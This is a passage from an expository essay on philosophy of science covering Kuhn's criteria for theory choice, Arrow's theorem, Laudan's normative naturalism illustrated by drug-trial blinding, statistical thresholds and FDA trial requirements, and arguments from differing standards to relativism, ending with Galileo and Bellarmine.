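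In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga (2015) doubts that scientists often have such information. For example, biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any adjustable constants to count. Okasha himself thinks scientists can rank theories by fruitfulness but not measure it. He also gives the example of Bayesian methods, in which scientists multiply a theory's initial probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. Stegenga replies that if Kuhn's values help to determine these probabilities, scientists need a rule for turning values into probabilities, and Arrow's theorem threatens that rule too.

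Stegenga adds that nobody has a principled list of which criteria should count as voters. Philosophers have proposed many other criteria, including explanatory power, elegance and, on a list by Helen Longino, applicability to human needs. Splitting simplicity into two criteria, as Okasha suggests, would also give it two votes.

In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha replies that he and Stegenga hardly disagree, because he had claimed only that richer information is available in some cases. He also corrects Stegenga's claim that two values must share a scale before scientists can compare them. If each value has its own scale with a natural zero, scientists can compare percentage changes, such as a 10% loss of scope with a 15% gain in accuracy. This is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

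Michael Morreau attacks the condition of unrestricted domain. He argues that a theory's simplicity is fixed. Copernicus's theory would have been a different theory if it had needed twice as many circles, so a rule for choosing theories need not cover a case in which the same theory is less simple. Accuracy is not fixed in this way, because the observations could have turned out differently. Morreau's objection blocks the reasoning above about two criteria, which requires several simplicity rankings of the same theories.

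Okasha accepts the point but denies that it removes the threat, because theorists have proved versions of Arrow's result with weaker conditions. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, likewise allows that some of these versions can apply to theory choice. The economist John Weymark showed that some rules satisfy the remaining conditions when there are two criteria that never produce ties and one of them is fixed. One such rule always puts the simplest theory first and ranks the others by accuracy. A scientist who followed it would accept the simplest theory however badly it fitted the data, so satisfying Arrow's conditions does not guarantee a sensible choice.

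Arrow's theorem shows that if scientists had only rankings of the theories and wanted one rule for every possible case, no rule would meet all of Arrow's requirements. It does not show that they choose irrationally. When they have richer information, they can use many different rules. Okasha recognizes that this leads back to Kuhn's claim that no single rule is uniquely correct, unless further conditions rule out all but one. Statisticians and Bayesians argue for their own rules, but their arguments cover only problems that they can state in terms of probabilities.

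### Grading the theories

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in the working paper *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, suggests that scientists grade theories instead of ranking them. A scientist can call a theory "Very Good" on simplicity and "Fair" on accuracy without measuring either, as reviewers of grant proposals often do. Boyer-Kassem imagines how an astronomer around 1600 might have graded the two systems:

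| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

Boyer-Kassem combines the grades by Majority Judgment, a method that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for elections and wine tastings. Each theory receives its median grade, the middle one when the grades are in order. Here both medians are Good, so the astronomer compares the grades on either side. Ptolemy's are Good and Fair, and Copernicus's are Very Good and Bad. Neither pair is better on both sides. In that case the theory whose grades are closer together ranks higher, so Ptolemy wins.

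Now suppose the astronomer gives simplicity double weight by entering its grade twice. Ptolemy then has Good, Good, Fair and Fair, while Copernicus has Very Good, Very Good, Good and Bad. The two middle grades are Good and Fair for Ptolemy but Very Good and Good for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins.

Infinitely many rules based on grades satisfy a set of eight conditions similar to Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem narrows these to one, Majority Judgment, by adding a ninth condition that limits how much a mistaken grade can change the result when the criteria conflict. Majority Judgment does not settle the disagreement over weights that Kuhn described, because two astronomers who follow it and agree on every grade can still choose different theories if they weight simplicity differently.

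A community has a further choice to make. Suppose three scientists grade a theory on three equally important criteria:

| | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 | Scientist 3 | Median for the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Criterion 2 | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Criterion 3 | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Median for the scientist | Good | Good | Fair | |

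The median of the scientists' overall grades is Good, but the median of the grades for the criteria is Fair. Boyer-Kassem shows that this difference can reverse the ranking of two theories. He would normally let each scientist reach an overall grade first, since scientists may understand the criteria differently. A funding agency that defines its criteria for everyone could instead start with the group's grade on each criterion and give applicants a reason for each grade.

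### How scientists with different priorities come to agree

If scientists may weight the values differently, it is not obvious why they ever settle on one theory. Kuhn thought these differences were useful at first. A new theory may fail, so a community spreads its risk when some members develop it and others keep improving the old one. If every astronomer had cared most about consistency with accepted physics, nobody would have worked on Copernicus's theory long enough to improve it.

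*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that scientists who weigh values differently can still agree on a theory if it is best on every value, because the weights then stop mattering. It uses a simple model to show how scientists could approach that point gradually. The paper objects to the suggestion that arguments for one theory accumulate until everyone accepts it, since people who disagree about the weights now may still disagree later.

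Suppose Copernicus's theory leads Ptolemy's by 2 points on simplicity and trails it by *d* points on consistency, and that they are equal otherwise. An astronomer gives simplicity a weight of *w* and consistency a weight of 1 − *w*. The astronomer will prefer Copernicus when 2*w* is greater than *d*(1 − *w*), that is, when

*w* > *d* / (*d* + 2).

If *d* is 6, only astronomers who give simplicity more than three quarters of the weight will choose Copernicus. If *d* falls to 2, anyone who gives it more than half will. If *d* falls to 0, everyone who cares about simplicity at all will choose Copernicus. Something like this happened in the seventeenth century, when Galileo and Newton developed a physics that allowed the Earth to move. Stegenga would doubt that anyone could measure such leads in points, but when *d* is 0 no measurement is needed, because Copernicus's theory is ahead on one value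 and behind on none.

In another of the paper's examples, Newton's physics beat its rival, Descartes's contact physics, on every value. This example is less clear, because attraction across empty space was inconsistent with what Descartes's followers already accepted, and Newton's theory prevailed only once most scientists had stopped counting that inconsistency against it.

### What studies of working scientists have found

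The room Kuhn's argument leaves for disagreement depends partly on how much scientists' priorities differ. In *Theoretical Virtues* (2022), Schindler surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers about the qualities they look for in a theory. The three groups had very similar orders of preference. Schindler concludes that theory choice is much more determinate than some philosophers have suggested.

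All three groups also preferred theories with few and concise principles to theories that are simple in the sense of assuming few kinds of things. But social scientists were particularly inclined to think that a theory's simplicity is a reason to believe it, while philosophers were not.

The survey is evidence against the idea that each discipline has its own priorities, but it is weaker evidence against Kuhn. A group can have a clear order of preference even if many of its members have a different one. Two chemists who both rank accuracy above simplicity may also disagree about how much accuracy they would give up for a much simpler theory. Kuhn's problem is about these trade-offs, which a ranking does not settle.

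In *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi searched JSTOR publications in nine subjects, from astronomy and botany to sociology, for words such as "accurate", "consistent" and "simple" within ten words of "theory", "model" or "hypothesis". Scientists used such words in fewer than 30% of the publications that mentioned models, 20% of those that mentioned theories and 15% of those that mentioned hypotheses. Accuracy, consistency and simplicity came up most often.

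These figures are a rough guide. The search counts "we use a simple model" even if the author is apologizing for the model rather than praising it. It also misses scientists who choose a theory for its accuracy but show this with a graph comparing its predictions with the data, without using the word. Still, scientists in very different fields mention the values Kuhn named without being asked, which suggests that he didn't just invent them.

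### Whether "values" is the right word

Kuhn called the five criteria values because they influence a choice without determining it. He compared them with freedom of speech and the protection of life and property, which people can value together even when they conflict. Norton objects that "criteria" would have worked as well, and that "values" is misleading in two ways.

Norton thinks scientists should want simplicity only as a means to the truth. People usually value things such as freedom for their own sake, and if scientists valued simplicity that way, they would want simple theories whether or not these were likely to be true. People can choose their values, and two communities can hold different ones without either being mistaken, but no community can choose which criteria lead to true theories. A community that judged theories by reading animal entrails would do badly even if everyone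 agreed on the method.

The University of Pittsburgh note supports the objection by comparing science to a cult, whose members may also share stable but vague values, weigh them against each other and argue about doctrine at length. According to the note, Kuhn's account fits the cult as well as it fits science, so it leaves out what makes science successful.

Kuhn can answer part of this. He wrote that scientists' values are "in part learned from" experience and change with it, so he did not think that scientists simply choose them. He also considered accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five values, because scientists are particularly unwilling to give up the power to predict and explain. A cult, by contrast, would not usually drop a doctrine whenever its predictions failed.

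Kuhn said less about why these values work. Asked why science keeps producing better techniques of prediction and control, he replied that he had "no answer at all", since an answer would solve the problem of induction, the ancient problem of how to justify conclusions about what nobody has yet observed. Norton thinks Kuhn gave up too easily, because one can show that a particular criterion leads towards the truth in particular cases without solving the whole problem. His easiest example is consistency. A theory that contradicts itself must contain at least one false statement, so scientists who want the truth have a reason to avoid such a theory.

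That argument works for a theory that contradicts itself, but Kuhn's criterion of consistency also requires agreement with other accepted theories, which is a good guide only if those theories are roughly right. Astronomers in 1560 who rejected Copernicus because a moving Earth contradicted the best available physics were using a sensible criterion, but it misled them because that physics was wrong. Norton can accept this, because he holds that criteria such as simplicity have no force of their own and stand in for facts about the subject. If Norton is right, scientists have to find out where each criterion can be trusted, and revise their use of it when they learn that the assumptions behind it were wrong.

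## Why methodological standards differ between fields and change over time

If Norton is right that scientists have to find out where a criterion such as simplicity works, they need a way to test their standards. In the 1980s, the American philosopher Larry Laudan proposed treating a methodological rule as a claim that a certain means leads to a certain end. Researchers can then collect evidence for or against that claim.

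### Rules as claims about means and ends

Many methodological rules look like plain commands. The philosopher Karl Popper told scientists to avoid *ad hoc* hypotheses, which are assumptions that someone adds to a theory only to save it from a failed prediction. Laudan thought such commands leave their purpose unstated. Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, gives Laudan's version of Popper's rule: anyone who wants to develop very risky theories ought to avoid ad hoc hypotheses. The general form is

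If you want X, do Y.

A rule of this form is a good one if doing Y leads to X more reliably than the alternatives do.

Laudan called his view *normative naturalism*. It is naturalistic because he thought people should test methods as they test other claims about the world, and normative because people can use the results to work out what they ought to do, given what they want. He relied on the principle that if one method has consistently promoted an aim in the past and its rivals have not, people should assume that it will probably keep doing better.

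On this account, two fields may need different rules because they have different aims, or because a method that works on one subject fails on another. Scientists may also discover that a method they trusted does not achieve their aim. In each case, the right rule depends on the aim and the facts, not on who accepts it.

### From open trials to double-blind ones

Laudan used the drug trial as an example of a change in method. Suppose a doctor gives a remedy to a hundred people with colds, and nearly all of them are well within ten days. Most colds clear up by then anyway, so the recoveries alone don't show that the remedy works. The doctor needs to compare these patients with similar people who did not take it.

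Even that comparison can mislead, because patients may feel better simply from receiving a treatment. In 1799 the English physician John Haygarth tested "Perkins tractors", metal rods that were supposed to relieve pain when drawn over the skin. He used wooden imitations on five patients with rheumatism, and four of them said they felt better. The next day he used the real rods, with much the same result. A fair trial therefore gives the comparison group a *placebo*, a dummy treatment, and does not tell patients which treatment they are getting. If only the patients do not know, the trial is single-blind.

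Doctors' expectations can also bias a trial. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, neurologists who knew which treatment each patient had received saw a benefit from one of them. Other neurologists, who examined the same patients without knowing, saw none. Doctors who know which patients have the real drug may also encourage them more, which strengthens the placebo effect in that group only. A double-blind trial prevents both problems by hiding who received which treatment from doctors as well as patients.

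The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines for sale, still explains its requirements this way. Its draft guidance for drug companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), asks for trials that can separate a drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. A comparison group controls for spontaneous changes, a placebo for patients' expectations, and blinding the assessors for biased observation.

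The history was less orderly than this sequence suggests. Investigators in Paris blindfolded people in 1784 to test Franz Mesmer's claims about "animal magnetism", but blinding became routine in drug trials only in the second half of the twentieth century. Still, the reasons for the change fit Laudan's account. Doctors wanted to know whether a treatment itself helped, and they learned that expectations could mislead them. Sankey's *The Problem of Rational Theory-Choice* uses single-blind drug tests as an example of a standard that scientists followed and later found inadequate.

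Someone who knows what a rule is for can also tell when it has failed and when it is unnecessary. The FDA warns that a trial can be designed as double-blind and still be inadequate. If a drug has obvious side effects, patients can guess that they are taking it, which could affect how far they walk in a six-minute test. The agency may also accept a trial with no placebo group when doctors know the normal course of a disease well and the effect is too large for bias to explain. Substantial shrinkage of a tumour after treatment may qualify, if tumours of that kind do not shrink on their own.

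### Why statistical thresholds differ

Researchers also have rules about how strong a statistical result must be. They calculate the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. If this probability is below a set threshold, they call the result *statistically significant*, or positive. Psychologists commonly use a threshold of 0.05. Geneticists who search the whole genome use 5 × 10⁻⁸, a million times lower.

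It might seem that geneticists are simply more cautious people, but most of the difference comes from how many of the hypotheses they test are true. Call this share the *prior*. The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a positive result when the effect is real. Out of all the hypotheses tested, a share equal to power × prior are true and give positive results. A further share equal to threshold × (1 − prior) are false but give positive results by chance. The share of positive results that are true is therefore

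(power × prior) / (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior)).

Suppose geneticists test a million places in the genome where people's DNA differs, and 100 of them affect a disease, so the prior is 1 in 10,000. With a power of 0.8, they will find 80 of the 100. At a threshold of 0.05, they will also get about 50,000 false positives, so 0.16% of their positive results will be true. At a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, they can expect 0.05 false positives, or one in every twenty searches, and about 99.9% of their positive results will be true.

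If half of the hypotheses were true, about 94% of positive results would already be true at a threshold of 0.05. The stricter threshold would raise that share only slightly, and researchers would need about five times as many participants to keep the same power.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, turns the calculation around and asks how many of the tested hypotheses have to be true if 95% of positive results are to be true. With a power of 0.8, the answers are:

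| Threshold | Share of tested hypotheses that must be true |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54% |
| 0.005 | 11% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | About 1 in 840,000 |

Larger samples alone cannot make up for a significance threshold that is too loose, because they raise a test's power, which cannot exceed 1. If one hypothesis in ten is true and the threshold is 0.05, then 31% of positive results are false even with a power of 1.

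In the 1990s and early 2000s, many geneticists studied *candidate genes*, chosen because their known function made a link to a disease seem plausible. For depression, a favourite was a gene involved in transporting the brain chemical serotonin. Researchers typically compared a few hundred people and used a threshold of 0.05, which would have been reasonable if half of their guesses had been right. But in 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression, using samples of up to about 443,000 people, and found that they were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

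In genome-wide association studies, researchers instead test common variants across the whole genome without guessing in advance which ones matter. They set their significance threshold by dividing 0.05 by one million, roughly the number of independent common variants. Geneticists kept the same idea of what counts as a true result, but they had learned that their guesses were much worse than they had thought, and cheaper technology let them collect enough DNA to meet a stricter test.

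Particle physicists similarly claim a discovery only at "five sigma", which means that chance alone would produce a signal that large about once in 3.5 million tries. Both teams that announced the Higgs boson in 2012 had reached this level. Like geneticists, physicists look in many places at once, so they expect some striking coincidences. In December 2015 both teams reported an unexpected surplus of photon pairs, well short of five sigma, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The surplus disappeared in 2016, when the teams had more data.

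A strict statistical threshold protects only against chance. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and their result passed the five-sigma threshold. The main cause was a badly connected cable. A statistical test for chance could not have revealed this fault, so physicists also want a second experiment with different equipment.

The two courtroom standards of proof differ because wrong verdicts have different costs. Statistical thresholds can differ even when errors cost the same, because some fields test far more false hypotheses than others. Researchers can still disagree, since nobody knows the prior probability of a hypothesis exactly and no calculation determines whether 95% is reliable enough. But two geneticists who disagree about the prior can settle much of their dispute by repeating old studies and counting how many give the same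 result.

### Psychology after the failed replications

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. Only 36% of the attempts gave a significant result in the same direction as the original.

Many psychologists blamed dishonest or careless research. Pollanen argues that honest researchers could have produced much the same figure. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, the power is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.05. Then about 44% of the positive results are true. If a repeat study detects 80% of real effects, and 2.5% of the false ones come out positive again in the same direction, the replication rate is

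0.44 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 0.025 ≈ 0.37,

or 36% without the rounding. The match is less impressive than it looks, because nobody has measured the prior directly. Pollanen elsewhere gives a range of 5% to 15% for exploratory social psychology, and by the same calculation this would allow any replication rate between about 23% and 45%. The argument does establish that low replication rates need not involve misconduct.

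Ordinary research habits can make false positives more common. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed that researchers who choose among a few outcomes, sample sizes and analyses can have a false positive rate of about 61% while believing it is 5%. At that rate, if one in ten tested hypotheses were true, at most about 15% of positive results would be correct, even if the researchers detected every real effect.

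Psychologists responded with new methodological rules. Many now *preregister* their studies, publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data. Some journals offer *registered reports*, where editors decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. Psychologists also use larger samples and share their data more often. In 2018 one group of researchers proposed lowering the usual significance threshold to 0.005 for new discoveries, but another group replied that researchers should choose a threshold for each study and justify it. The second proposal fits the formula better, since no single threshold suits every prior.

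Following Laudan's approach, we can test whether such rules work. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. We would expect this gap if the new format stops researchers from hiding failures, although psychologists may also choose it for their riskier ideas.

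### How many trials a new drug needs

The number of trials the FDA requires to approve a drug has also changed. AMR.Solutions' *FDA substantial effectiveness guidance and EMA evaluation of antifungal agents concept paper* (2026) traces the requirement to 1962, when a new law demanded "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The FDA explains in the notice accompanying its draft guidance that people generally took this to mean two trials. In 1997 Congress added that one trial could be enough if the company also had confirmatory evidence, such as results from a closely related disease.

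The FDA increasingly used this option. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the new drugs the agency approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study. In February 2026 two senior officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, made this the official default, announcing in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that the agency would normally ask for one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

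They accept the statistical case for a second trial. If a drug does nothing, a single trial will wrongly show a benefit 250 times in 10,000, and two trials will both wrongly show one only about 6 times. But they argue that a second trial matters most when companies test substances with almost no prior promise. Researchers now usually know how a drug is supposed to work and can measure its effects in the body before a large trial begins.

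The formula shows how much depends on that claim. This table assumes that the trials are independent and that each has a power of 0.9 and a 2.5% chance of favouring a useless drug.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Positive results that are true, one trial | Positive results that are true, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 97.3% | 99.9% |

If half of the drugs tested work, requiring a second successful trial screens out few useless drugs and raises the share of effective drugs rejected from 10% to 19%. If only one in ten works, a fifth of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless. The FDA likewise says in its guidance that the right threshold depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. When the biology is poorly understood, the usual threshold may be too loose for a single trial.

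So the new default can be defended as a better way to reach an old goal, if Prasad and Makary are right about modern drug development. They support this with the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug whose effect was so large that it changed national death rates, but one success is weak evidence about the average drug. They also give reasons unrelated to accuracy. A large trial costs between 30 and 150 million dollars, and they want drugs to reach patients sooner.

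A second trial can also catch errors that the formula leaves out, such as a mistake at one hospital. Prasad and Makary answer that two trials with the same flaw, such as an outdated comparison drug, will both mislead. They reserve the right to require more trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the outcome is only short-term. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

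The guidance followed in June 2026 and is still a draft. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* points out that the law has allowed approval on one trial since 1997, so the agency changed only its practice. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only when they are "exceptionally compelling". Its leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a rigid default. The two agencies have similar aims and much of the same evidence but disagree about how often one trial is enough.

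### When scientists disagree about aims

The people in these disputes mostly shared an aim, such as finding out which drugs work. It is harder to see how scientists could settle a dispute about which aims to have. Laudan thought other philosophers had made this look impossible by accepting what he called the *hierarchical model*, in which people settle disputes at each level by appealing to the level above.

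| Level | Example of a dispute | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and theories | Does this drug relieve pain? | Shared methodological rules |
| Methodological rules | Must the trial be double-blind? | Shared aims |
| Aims | Must a theory of gravity give a mechanical cause? | Nothing |

Laudan used the model to explain why philosophers of science repeatedly faced opposite difficulties. Those who believed in one scientific method could explain why scientists agree, but not why they sometimes disagree for decades. Kuhn and Feyerabend could explain the disagreements, but had trouble explaining how they end. On Laudan's account, both sides assumed that aims justify methods and methods justify theories, but never the reverse.

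Laudan's alternative is the *reticulated*, or net-like, model, in which scientists can use each of their theories, methods and aims to assess the others. Aims help to justify methods, but a discovery about the world can show that a method does not serve its aim, as the discovery of observer bias did. Theories and methods can also show that an aim cannot be achieved. Scientists revise one part at a time and judge the change by the parts they have kept.

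In Laudan's example, many eighteenth-century scientists said they accepted only what they could draw directly from observation. But some of their most successful theories were about things nobody could see, such as Franklin's electrical fluid. Thinkers such as David Hartley and Georges-Louis Le Sage argued that scientists should instead propose hypotheses and test their consequences. They could point to theories their opponents already admired, so they did not first have to persuade those opponents to adopt a new aim.

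Dudley Shapere held a similar view, and *Rationality and Methodological Change* (Abímbólá 2006) sets out Shapere's main example. Astrophysicists said that they could "directly observe" the centre of the Sun, although it lies beneath some 400,000 miles of dense matter. Light from the centre takes at least 100,000 years to reach the surface and changes completely on the way. The reactions that produce this light also produce neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Physicists tried to detect some in a 400,000-litre tank of cleaning fluid deep in a mine, where a neutrino would occasionally turn a chlorine atom into argon. They counted detecting neutrinos as direct observation of the centre because their theories implied that neutrinos arrive unaltered.

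What counted as an observation thus depended on what physicists believed about neutrinos, and part of that belief was wrong. The experiment detected only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted. Physicists later established that neutrinos change type on their way to Earth and that the tank could detect only one type. They used other methods to find the error in the assumptions behind this one, and could then interpret the old results correctly.

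Laudan also proposed tests for aims, mainly that people should give up an aim when they have no reason to think they can achieve it. *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* (Cíntora, 1999) distinguishes three ways an aim can fail this test. It may be impossible to achieve, like certainty about universal laws in a vast universe where nobody can check every case. Its supporters may be unable to say what they mean by it, which can happen with simplicity. Or scientists may be unable to tell whether they have achieved it, which is Laudan's objection to truth as an aim.

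Cíntora objects that this test is too strict, because people can approach an ideal they will never reach. A judge who knows that perfect justice is impossible can still make a court fairer. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, likewise thinks it can be rational to work for world peace even if it is unattainable. They are right about this, but Laudan could meet the objection by requiring only that people can get closer to an aim and have some way to tell when they do.

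That change would make it more pressing to answer Cíntora's other objection, that the test lets in bad aims. A creationist might want theories that agree with a literal reading of the Torah, which is a clear and achievable aim. Laudan excludes it by also requiring new aims to preserve most of the work that scientists regard as exemplary. When Cíntora asks why Newton's work should count as exemplary, the answer is that it helps people predict and control events. Someone who cares more about scripture than about prediction can reject that answer without contradiction. Laudan can tell the creationist that the aim is a poor guide to the age of rocks, but this is an objection only if the creationist also wants to get the age right.

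### Whether some standards have to stay fixed

The British philosopher John Worrall thought the reticulated model led to relativism. Sankey quotes Worrall's review of Laudan's book: "If no principles of evaluation stay fixed, then there is no objective viewpoint". Suppose physicians in 1750 judged treatments by the testimony of grateful patients, and physicians today judge them by double-blind trials. By today's standards, medicine has made great progress. But if every standard can change, Worrall argued, we can say only that medicine has progressed relative to the standards we happen to accept now. People with other standards might say the opposite, and neither side would be objectively right.

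Laudan replied in 1989 that a method is not justified just because it stays the same. Astrologers could follow the same rules for two thousand years without making their predictions any better. Even if scientists had always used one method, a relativist could still ask why anyone should use it. Scientists are entitled to their present methods if they can show that some methods work better than others, even if their methods differ from those of three centuries ago. If they can't show this, having always used the same methods would not help.

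Worrall answered that nobody can fully meet this demand, because every justification relies on something that a determined sceptic can question. At some point, he wrote, "we must stop arguing and 'dogmatically' assert certain basic principles of rationality". He conceded that if Laudan was right to call this relativism, "then relativism wins". But he thought the more serious threat came from opponents who deny that any standard is fixed. They can say that their own principles, though unpopular today, may be accepted tomorrow, and ask why they should give them up.

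Sankey sides with Laudan on the main question. Scientists do not need a method that has never changed, because they can compare two methods by how well they serve an aim. A physician can judge that double-blind trials show more reliably than testimonials which treatments work, and the reason would have been just as good in 1750, when nobody used such trials. Sankey grants that Worrall's regress is a serious problem, but he thinks Laudan can stop it, for practical purposes, at the principle of learning from experience. Philosophers with rival views about method all accept that principle, and nobody could learn from experience without it. Scientists never need the further justification that a sceptic might demand.

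This brings Laudan closer to Worrall than either of them suggested. Laudan says that even his principle is open to revision, but it is hard to see how experience could teach anyone to stop learning from experience. He also denied that all of science's methods had changed. Worrall could accept that rules about blinding and statistical thresholds change, as long as something more basic remains. They still disagree about why the basic principle is worth having. Laudan's view is more convincing here, because a bad principle can last a long time and still be bad.

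Freedman thinks that Laudan's naturalism leads to a mild relativism anyway. Her argument starts from his test for aims, which is that people should give up unattainable ones. Naturalists cannot claim to know this by pure reason. They can say only that scientists often give up such aims, and even Laudan admitted that scientists have abandoned aims for other reasons. Another scientific tradition might care more about whether research is useful or can attract funding. When two traditions judge aims by different tests, a naturalist has no higher test for ranking them.

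Freedman does not find this alarming. People can still tell good reasons from bad ones within a tradition, and they can be mistaken about what its standards require. Relativists lose only the ability to rank whole traditions with conflicting standards, and naturalists should never have expected to be able to do that.

Freedman's argument is much stronger for aims than for methods. Whether blinding prevents biased observation does not depend on a researcher's tradition. She also describes conflicts between traditions in general terms, without working through a case in which the two sides shared no aim. Even the followers of Descartes and Newton, who disagreed about whether gravity needed a mechanical cause, both wanted accurate predictions. That shared aim did not settle their dispute, which supports Freedman, but Laudan would say that decades of failed searching gave physicists a good reason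 to stop asking for a cause.

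## The argument from differing standards to relativism

Worrall conceded to Laudan that a determined sceptic can question every justification of a method. Ancient Greek sceptics had already made an argument out of this point, and relativists can adapt it to reach a different conclusion. Their version has four steps:

1. Different communities and eras accept different epistemic standards.
2. Anyone who tries to justify a basic standard ends up in an endless regress, argues in a circle or simply asserts it.
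3. So no community's basic standards are better justified than another's.
4. So beliefs are justified only relative to a set of standards, and no set is more correct than every other.

### The problem of the criterion

The second step comes from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician of about AD 200. A tower may look round from far away and square from close up. To decide which appearance is correct, an observer needs a test, or criterion, such as "Trust the closer view", and a reason to accept it. A second criterion could supply that reason, but it would need a third to support it, and so on without end. Using closer views to show that closer views are reliable is circular. An observer who adopts the criterion without a reason can't object when someone else adopts the opposite one. Philosophers call this difficulty the *problem of the criterion*.

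Sextus belonged to the Pyrrhonian school, whose members responded by suspending judgement. Sankey (2012), in *Scepticism, relativism and the argument from the criterion*, describes how a relativist can respond instead. On this view, if nobody can justify any basic standard, all of them have equal standing, and a belief can be justified only by the standards people happen to use where it is formed. Sankey rejects relativism, but he thinks this is probably the most fundamental argument for it.

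One argument for relativism is that rival communities have no neutral standard. Siegel replies that they need only a standard that is neutral in the dispute at hand. Sankey points out that a sceptic can still ask what justifies that standard, which starts a regress of justification. He is right, but this challenge applies equally to both parties, so it gives neither a reason to think the other's standards are as good as its own.

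### Why the argument might lead to scepticism instead

Markus Seidel and J. Adam Carter, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubt the argument's last step. If all standards equally lack justification, local standards lack it too, and it is unclear how they could justify anybody's beliefs. The premises seem to support the sceptic's conclusion, that nobody's beliefs are justified, better than they support relativism.

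Steven Hales defends relativism by elimination. He imagines a deadlock about the soul between someone who relies on analytic philosophy and someone who relies on the Catholic Catechism. They can argue until one gives in, compromise, discover they meant different things, accept scepticism, or become relativists. Hales finds relativism the most satisfactory. Carter objects that a belief can end a quarrel without being true, and that Hales dismisses scepticism too quickly.

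Carter also questions the third step, because philosophers have defended each of the three outcomes the sceptic rejects. Foundationalists think some beliefs need no further support, coherentists think beliefs can support one another within a system, and infinitists think an endless series of reasons is harmless. A relativist who uses the sceptic's argument has to show that all three are wrong.

Boghossian (2008), in *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa*, gives an answer close to foundationalism. He thinks people may use their basic standards without justifying them first, provided they have no legitimate reason to doubt them. If they had to justify them first, nobody could begin to reason. People would have a legitimate reason to doubt their standards if they met others with a coherent and fundamentally different epistemic system whose achievements were impressive enough. Even then, he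 thinks they would probably become sceptics rather than relativists.

Ernest Sosa objected that this seems too generous to people who believe in the gambler's fallacy and have never met anyone who reasons differently. Boghossian allows that people can be justified in believing that a bad rule is correct, just as they can be justified in other false beliefs. So people may be permitted to use a standard that isn't a good one. Boghossian's answer also depends on how often people meet a fundamentally different system, and the American philosopher Richard Rorty thought that Galileo had met one.

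### Galileo and Bellarmine

With his telescope, Galileo saw thousands of unknown stars, the phases of Venus and four moons circling Jupiter. He thought these observations supported Copernicus, but Cardinal Robert Bellarmine warned him not to promote the theory. In a popular story, Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope because he had better evidence in the Bible. MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, calls the story apocryphal and says the relativist's example is better without it, because if Bellarmine did look, the two men drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

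According to MacFarlane, Bellarmine accepted that Copernicus's theory correctly predicted the motions of the heavens, but denied that Galileo's evidence was enough to show it was literally true. He gave great weight to biblical passages such as Solomon's remark that the Sun rises, goes down and hurries back to where it rose. Galileo relied on his senses and his understanding of the telescope, and did not count such passages as evidence about astronomy.

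In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty asked what makes Scripture a bad source of evidence about the heavens. He thought people today separate scientific evidence from religious belief because Galileo won, so they cannot use that separation to show that Galileo deserved to win. Rorty saw no "objective" standard behind the separation, and compared Galileo's dispute to the one between Kerensky and Lenin, rival leaders in the Russian Revolution.

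Boghossian tried to state the standards each man used. He gave both of them these three:

- *Observation*: if something looks to you to be so, and conditions are suitable, you have some justification for believing it.
- *Deduction*: if you are justified in believing something, you are justified in believing what obviously follows from it.
- *Induction*: if you have seen one kind of event follow another often enough, you are justified in believing that it always will.

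Bellarmine also used a fourth standard, *Revelation*, which gives some justification to what the Bible presents as the word of God. He could defend it only by citing the Bible. But Galileo could not defend Observation without observing, or Induction without assuming that what had worked before would work again.

Boghossian replies to Rorty that Bellarmine shared Galileo's basic standards. Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible, expected its words to be the same the next day and deduced what they implied about the heavens. He also used his eyes to see that the Sun was shining or that the Moon was half full. Boghossian thinks it would be arbitrary to let Scripture overrule eyesight about the sky but not about things on Earth. He finds it more plausible that Bellarmine thought there was ordinary evidence that God had revealed the Bible. The two men would then have disagreed about whether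 that evidence was good, and they could have discussed this using standards they shared.

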